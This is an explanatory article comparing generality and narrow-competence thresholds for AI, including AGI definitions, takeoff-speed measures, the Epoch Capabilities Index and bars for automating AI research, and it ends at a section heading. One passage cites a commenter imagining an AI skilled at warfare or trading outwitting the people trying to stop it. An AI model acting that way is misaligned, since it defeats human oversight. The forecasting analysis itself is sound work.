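# Generality and narrow competence as AI capability thresholds: definitions, forecasts and effects on takeoff speed

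## The two kinds of threshold and what takeoff speed means

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually estimate when AI systems will reach a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability such as doing most office work or carrying out AI research without human help. Forecasters also use thresholds to estimate how much time people will have to react once AI becomes highly capable.

Most of the thresholds in use are one of two kinds. A system passes a generality threshold when it reaches a set level across most or all of a wide range of abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, on most definitions, a generality threshold. A system passes a narrow competence threshold when it reaches a set level in one field of work, whatever it can do elsewhere. AI research gets the most attention of any field because a system good enough at it could help build its own successors.

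### Abilities as a profile

A system's profile is a list of scores, one for each ability, say from 0 to 100. A threshold is a rule that turns the profile into a pass or a fail. Two imaginary systems show how much the result depends on the rule.

| System | Programming | Every other ability | Narrow bar: 90 in programming | General bar: 50 in every ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | Passes | Fails |
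| B | 60 | 60 | Fails | Passes |

Which system is more advanced depends on the rule chosen. Raising A's programming score to 100 would bring it no closer to the general threshold, because its weakest scores hold it back. B would need another 30 points in programming to meet the narrow threshold, and gains in law or chemistry would not count.

The two kinds of bar are partly dependent, though, because a system that scores at least 70 in every ability has also passed any narrow bar of 70 or below. The height of the general bar therefore partly determines which bar systems can pass first. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses one bar of each kind. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research, making human researchers unnecessary. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks. AI research is presumably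 one of those tasks, so a TED-AI would almost certainly be a SAR too, and SAR should arrive first or at the same time. If the general bar is instead set at the level of an ordinary professional, either bar could be passed first, because a system could match the average lawyer, accountant and programmer and still be a mediocre AI researcher.

Whether AI passes the general threshold also depends on what counts as the system. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and says this could be many narrow AIs working together. A hundred specialists like A, each scoring 95 in a different field, would pass the general threshold together, though each would fail it alone.

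AI systems are better at some tasks than others, so the first system to reach human level in everything would probably be well above it in many things. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of self-driving cars. A car has to be acceptable at every part of driving before it can replace a human driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles.

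### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is how long it will be until AI reaches a stated threshold. Forecasters give takeoff speed as the time AI takes to get from one stated threshold to a much higher one, so a fast takeoff is a short one.

Each term has a definite meaning only when the thresholds are specified. Suppose that AI passes 90 in programming in 2030, 50 in every ability in 2034, and 90 in every ability in 2035. Two observers who agree on all these dates can still report different takeoff lengths. If both count 2035 as the end, takeoff lasts five years measured from the programming threshold but one year measured from the general threshold of 50.

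Timelines have the same problem. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists several end points that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Even on the same day, one team can give quite different odds for different thresholds. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected SAR in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, but put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

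The best-known definition of takeoff is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defines it as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. "Human level" is ambiguous, for example, because a system with uneven abilities reaches it in some areas years before others.

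Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate 100 percent. He calls the starting point "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the economy. He starts below human level because Bostrom's interval leaves out the period between AI that is "sub-human but hugely impactful" and human-level AI, and he thinks the bigger disagreement is about that period.

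The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from a narrow threshold. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), takeoff runs from the Automated Coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AC is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Others use the same starting point but a different endpoint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses top-expert-dominating AI.

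| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Probably minutes to years |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% of them | Median 3 years |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI could do 20% of tasks in AI software and hardware research | 100% of them | Median 5 years |
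| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year |
| Eli Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AC | ASI | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | AC | Top-expert-dominating AI | 18 months at full speed |

Davidson's three figures range from under a year to five years, even though they all rest on one view of how AI will develop. Davidson thinks AI research may be much easier to automate than the economy at large, which helps explain the gap between three and five years. If so, AI will already do most of the tasks in AI research by the time it can do 20 percent of the tasks in the economy, and a takeoff measured from a research threshold will have started some time earlier.

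An estimate that starts at AC includes the time AI takes to get from skill at coding to ability at nearly everything, while Bostrom's interval starts after that. A forecast of one year from AC to superintelligence is therefore much bolder than a forecast of one year from AGI to superintelligence, although both are called a one-year takeoff. The group's scenario *AI 2027* made the bolder kind of forecast. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), it had AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027.

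### Jumps, fast progress and short waits

"Discontinuous", "fast" and "soon" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size in years of earlier progress gained at once. In its example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

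AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain some, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier rate of progress. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

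The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. This matters for AI because much of the argument is about which curve progress is following.

Progress can be very fast without any jump. Suppose AI capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Five doublings then take a little over 23 months and multiply capability by 32, and every step follows from the pattern. AI Impacts writes that a loop in which AI improves AI "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step is only a little faster than the last, though the difference might not be obvious to people living through it.

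A jump can also come with a slow takeoff. For example, a system might score 20 in programming when scores typically rise by two points a year. If its successor scores 60 a year later, that is a discontinuity of 19 years. If progress then returns to two points a year, reaching the bar of 90 will take another 15 years.

Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy treats takeoff time as roughly the distance between the two thresholds divided by the average speed of progress between them. A forecaster who believes the second threshold is not much harder to reach than the first can therefore predict a short takeoff without expecting progress to speed up.

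### Capability and impact

All of the intervals in the table concern capability takeoff, the growth in what AI systems can do. Impact takeoff is the growth in what they change in the world, and it depends on whether people use them. Davidson separates the two by saying that AI "could readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do.

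Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition based on impact, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, which is extremely rapid by historical standards. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could easily be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, and people using the two vocabularies have sometimes argued mostly about this difference in definitions.

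Measures of total output can also mislead about how AI itself is growing. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose everything else stays at 100, while the AI part starts at 0.1 and quadruples every year. After four years total output is only about 126. The first one-year doubling begins about half a year later, when output is around 150, and no four-year doubling has come before it. By Christiano's test this is not a slow takeoff, yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. At first it was too small to noticeably affect the total.

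Conversely, AI could improve enormously inside a few companies while output barely moves. This is part of why Davidson chose not to define takeoff by economic growth, and Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, calls world output overrated for this purpose. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and impact will move closely together, while those who expect a rapid one argue that they might not, and that most of the acceleration could be over before outsiders notice.

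### Which threshold would start a rapid rise

In Bostrom's account, AI reaches general human level before it reaches the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. But a system needs only certain skills to improve AI. AI Impacts observe that feedback from AI improving AI could begin once AI is at human level in AI development, possibly well before anyone would call it human-level in general. Mowshowitz expects the narrower competence to come first, with a SAR taking over AI research and building better AI, and a TED-AI following soon after.

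A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a takeoff might not need general intelligence at any stage, if a system became good enough at something like warfare or financial trading and could outwit the people trying to stop it. There may also be no rapid rise. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough, for long enough, to dominate events.

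The question is which threshold, if either, starts a rapid rise in capability, and by what mechanism. If generality is the trigger, the scores to watch are a system's lowest ones, and a long list of things AI still does badly is some reassurance. If skill at AI research is enough, that list could still be long when progress takes off.

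## How generality is defined and scored

The earlier example simply assumed a general bar of 50 in every ability. Setting a real bar means making hard choices about which abilities to include, what counts as human level in each, and how to combine uneven results. The main definitions of AGI differ on all three, and surveys and prediction markets add their own definitions, so a system can count as AGI under some definitions but not others.

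### Performance and breadth

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. Its rows rank how well a system performs a given task compared with people, and its two columns describe generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that they define generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the percentiles for the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

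| Level | Name | Performance required across most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Anything short of Level 2 |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column only.

Because the rule requires a given level of performance on "most" tasks, a system at the 90th percentile on nine tasks out of ten is, on a plain reading, an Expert AGI even if it cannot do the tenth at all. The rule counts passes and ignores how bad the failures are. The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. Accounts of the framework disagree about where it puts the systems of its own time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AI of around 2024 at Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in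 AGI* (2026) classifies it as Competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Google DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

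Informal definitions often work the same way as the grid. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI by that test because it still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks. The definition doesn't specify how many experts or how much of the work counts as "most", so people could disagree about whether a system this close to the threshold qualifies.

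### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses a fixed list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 is AGI. The 10 points are split among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall.

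| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models would presumably score higher, but these two profiles show how the method works. The total score more than doubled in two years, while three of the ten abilities did not improve at all. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people work around this by giving models very long inputs, which the models can reread instead of remembering. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that this one fails on tasks that need days or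 weeks of accumulated context.

"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its equal weights are a choice. Under them, speed on simple mental tasks counts as much as reasoning. If long-term memory storage carried 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. The framework describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed test, so two graders could score the same system differently.

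*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly because psychologists had settled its list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI. A developer therefore cannot pass by picking the abilities its system is good at. The paper also finds two weaknesses. Covering the ten abilities does not show that a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it.

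Hendrycks and colleagues' score covers the abilities of an educated person, and they warn against using it to predict automation or economic value. They also define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. On their account, a system that scores well below 100 could already be running AI research.

### Rules for combining scores

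The total in the table is an ordinary average, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 81, which looks close to its usual score, but a minimum of 0. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is also 0 because one zero makes the whole product zero.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because exceptional performance in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. It proposes a family of averages, each calculated by raising every score to a power p, taking the mean, and raising the result to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the minimum. The final score averages the results over a range of p, so nobody has to choose a single degree of strictness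 about weak areas.

The two models look very different depending on which of several scoring rules is applied to their published profiles, with each ability rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Nine 90s and a 0 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abilities at 50 or above | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 81 | 27 | 57 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 73 | 15 | 49 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
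| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest scoring rules give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 is plainly the better model. They can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a developer raised GPT-5's long-term memory storage score from 0 to 50 and changed nothing else. The ordinary mean would rise from 57 to 62, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 57. Whether someone found a discontinuity in generality would therefore depend on the formula they used.

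*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule than taking the minimum over abilities. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. To reach a given level, the system must meet a separate threshold in every family. The thresholds can differ, so a designer can demand a lot of reasoning and only a little memory. The level it labels AGI also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which makes skill at improving AI part of a scale of generality.

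The right rule depends on whether something else can make up for the system's weaknesses. A company that uses AI to draft contracts can have a person handle whatever the system does badly, so a high mean is very useful. The self-driving car in the earlier example has no such help, so its weakest ability matters most. Replacing a human worker completely is more like the car example. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this when they say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

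### Generality as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to judging intelligence by lists of skills. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises the argument, benchmarks measure skill, and with enough training data developers can make a system skilled without giving it any general capacity to reason. On this view, intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns something new. If two systems play a game equally well but one needed a thousand times more practice, the other is more intelligent.

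Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

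In early results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent on another.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software from the model's developer preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The score varied between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning the model did, but was at least 96.7 percent at every setting with the developer's software. Much of Astra's trouble therefore seems to have been in remembering what it had worked out, which fits the weakness in memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in earlier models.

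With the developer's software and the most reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and they are only one family of puzzles, while the definition covers any skill a human can acquire. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game but not its experience in training, so it cannot fully address Chollet's original complaint that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data. Unfamiliar games make that harder, and Astra's result is strong evidence that current AI can learn some new things quickly, but it does not show how far that ability extends to learning a job over several months.

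### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a statistical method to combine the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method.

Models are tested on different benchmarks, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. A simple average of scores would therefore not work. The original dataset had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The index uses a method from educational testing, where students who sit different exams also have to be compared. If some models have been tested on both of two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder.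 A model tested only on the first can then be compared with a model tested only on the second.

The method assigns each model a capability, C. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises or falls from that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, the first of Chollet's tests, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

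A computer program then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the observed scores at once. Ho and colleagues did this by minimising the squared errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives a 90 percent interval around each model's score. The fit doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so any trend over time comes from the test results alone.

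Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models and has meaning only in such comparisons. Each additional point multiplies the odds, meaning the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100 percent, by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete when the index began.

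By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, where the best score was 173. That is 23 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, Opus 4.5 ranked second when Anthropic released it in November 2025 and now ranks 65th, with a score of 152. Small differences are less meaningful because Epoch AI refits the whole dataset as results arrive, which can shift existing scores. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 23 October.

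The formula helps interpret the jump on ARC-AGI-3. If that test had the same slope as the first ARC-AGI, going from 0.43 to 62.7 percent would take a rise of about 28 points on the index. Lee's figures put GPT-6 Astra only 16 points above GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.5. Either ARC-AGI-3 is a much steeper test, or Astra gained something specific that its overall capability does not account for. Under both explanations, a fairly ordinary rise in the index can accompany a very large gain on a single benchmark.

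An index like this could also help detect a takeoff. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations without acceleration, so they recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate further. Others have since used the index to look for acceleration at Anthropic.

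### Whether one factor explains the scores

Giving each model a single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Whether both benchmarks came from the same category, such as maths or coding, made fairly little difference. Ho and colleagues found that their single score accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

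Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, just as eighteen-year-olds would outscore ten-year-olds on almost any school exam. That is weak evidence about whether models of the same generation have the same strengths.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what remains after removing the common factor. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the search on what is left. The first combination captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant, but models that scored high on it were good at working through computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths.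 The top five were all versions of Claude.

Other researchers have found different structures. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, two studies from 2023 disagree: Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes the conflict partly to the tests used, because this kind of analysis is reliable only when the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

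Even a strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Language models trained on ordinary web text once overtook specialised systems at task after task, which seems to fit the deep explanation. The Claude pattern and developers' spending on training data for particular industries seem to fit the contingent explanation better.

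The answer affects which threshold comes first. If the common factor is deep, a company can hardly build an excellent AI researcher without also making the system better at law and medicine, so AI should reach the narrow and general thresholds fairly close together. If the factor is contingent, a company could focus on research skills and improve them far more than other abilities. The correlations can't show which is true, because developers have so far mostly tried to improve everything.

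### What a single score leaves out

Gaps in a model's abilities have little effect on its ECI score. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Under the original least-squares method, with the benchmarks' values held fixed, a model that scores 90 percent on all ten has a capability of about 161. A model that scores 90 percent on nine and 0 on the tenth gets about 157. The drop is less than four points, roughly the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Lee's comparison.

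Epoch AI warns of the opposite problem with highly specialised models, which may score low despite being very capable in their own fields. System A from the earlier example, with 95 in programming and 20 in everything else, would look unimpressive even if it was about to take over writing AI software.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity that recover some of the detail. According to its *Domain-specific ECI* page, Epoch AI calculates the maths and software indices by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculating a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone interested in the automation of coding would therefore have ranked Fable 5.1 higher. Astra scored 170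 in maths.

Epoch AI scales each of these separate indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which limits their use for tracking a narrow threshold. They can show that a model is unusually good at software for its general level, but not whether AI as a whole has been improving faster at software than at other things.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on the general index sped up around 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for these models was two to three times as steep as for earlier ones, on the index and on two other measures. All three draw heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The general index may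 therefore partly reflect faster progress in a few fields.

The ECI scale also has no point that marks human level, so models have to be compared with people separately. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models realistic tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks overstate ability because most benchmark tasks are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

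## How a narrow bar is defined: the case of AI research

A system can score low on a general index even when it is close to taking over AI research, so forecasters who care about that possibility set a separate bar for AI research. They watch this field more than any other because AI that is good at it could help build its successors.

They also watch it because progress could become very fast. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better software can make AI more capable on the chips a company already has, so nobody has to wait for new factories. They expect that soon after AI can do all of this research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*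 that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate will happen within months.

AI research is narrow only compared with everything people do. It includes thinking of ideas, writing code, choosing which experiments to run with limited computing power, and interpreting ambiguous results. A system's ability can vary as much across these tasks as it does between law and chemistry, so setting a bar for AI research raises the problems of defining AGI on a smaller scale.

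### Four ways to draw the bar

| Kind of bar | Question it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | How much of the work can AI do? | Davidson's 20% and 100% of AI research tasks |
| Parity | Can AI do the job of a particular kind of expert? | The superhuman coder of *AI 2027* |
| Replacement | Would the company sooner lose its people or its AI? | Automated Coder (AC) |
| Effect | How many times faster is progress? | Anthropic's doubling threshold |

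A bar based on the share of tasks AI can do provides useful measurements long before AI can do everything. Davidson's 20 and 100 percent marks are bars of this kind. According to the AI Futures Project, the model behind them measures the distance between them in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs.

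The difficulty is deciding what total the share is measured against. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If output rose from 1 unit to 8, people's share of less than 20 percent could be almost 1.6 units, which is more than everything they wrote before. AI can therefore have a very large share of the code even if people write as much as before, because it has added so much new code.

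A parity bar avoids this by setting the threshold at the ability to do a particular kind of worker's job. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Whether an AI meets such a bar depends heavily on which worker is chosen and how uneven the AI's abilities are. A new recruit remembers what the team agreed last week and asks for help when confused. An AI that can't do these things reliably might be unable to replace the recruit, even if it writes better code than the team's most senior engineer.

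The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is a much more demanding parity bar, because its definition includes speed and the number of copies. An AI qualifies only if a company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. Each copy must also finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers could therefore run 3,000 copies, which would do as much coding as 90,000 engineers as good as its best. The tasks include building experiments but not thinking of them or choosing which to run.

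Those remaining skills make up research taste, which the AI Futures Project describes as setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of AI research, must match the top human researcher in research taste. The group also defines a higher level, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher at a leading AI project is twice that person's lead over the project's median researcher.

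Eth and Davidson use the term AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA) for systems that can fully automate every task in AI R&D. They also describe these systems as able to substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. ASARA is therefore the share-of-tasks bar set at 100 percent, and it is also a parity bar, since "any" worker includes the best one. In practice, it is close to SAR. Unlike the definition of the superhuman coder, ASARA's definition does not require a particular speed or number of copies. Eth and Davidson argue separately that there would be many copies, based on the computing power they expect companies to have by then.

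### Only AI against only humans

AC is a different sort of bar because it describes a company's choice rather than what the AI can do. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has AC once it would rather dismiss all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. The test therefore compares what the company could code with only AI to what it could code with only humans. Whether people still add something when they work alongside AI is a separate question and can have a different answer, as three imaginary companies show. The numbers are the amount of useful software each could produce in a month.

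| Company | Only humans | Only AI | Both together | Has AC? | Do people still add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Z | 20 | 100 | 100 | Yes | No |

At Company X, AI has multiplied output by five, but it is nearly useless without people to direct and correct it, so the company would keep its engineers over the AI if it had to choose. Company Y would keep its AI, but it still has good reason to employ its engineers because losing them would reduce its output by 40 percent. Company Z is the only one of the three whose engineers could leave without a noticeable difference in the software.

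Company Y has passed the bar for AC, but an observer there could easily think that AC was still far off, because the engineers are busy, their managers can point to problems that only the engineers can solve, and the company may even be hiring. Nor does a company have AC just because its people can't imagine working without AI. That is also true at Company X, which does not have AC. Engineers can depend on something that can't write software on its own, as they do on electricity.

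In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described AC as able to "fully automate an AGI project's coding work", replacing the whole coding staff. Read literally, this describes Company Z. The later wording also covers Company Y, so it is easier to satisfy. The time between reaching Company Y and reaching Company Z might be short or long, depending on how hard the last human contributions are to automate. A reader who has the wrong company in mind could misread a forecast for AC by that amount.

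No company is likely to run the experiment, so someone has to guess both the human-only output and the AI's output. The human-only output may be especially hard to guess, because engineers who have worked with AI for years may be out of practice, and AI may have written much of the code they would have to maintain. If these problems cut Company X's human-only output from 20 to 8, it would pass the AC test even though its AI, still at 10, had not improved. An evaluator could prevent this by comparing AI with engineers as they were in some fixed year, but then the company's real choice would no longer determine whether it passed.

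AC also covers only coding, so a company that has it still needs people to decide what to investigate, unless its AI is good at that too. SAR includes that work because it requires an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

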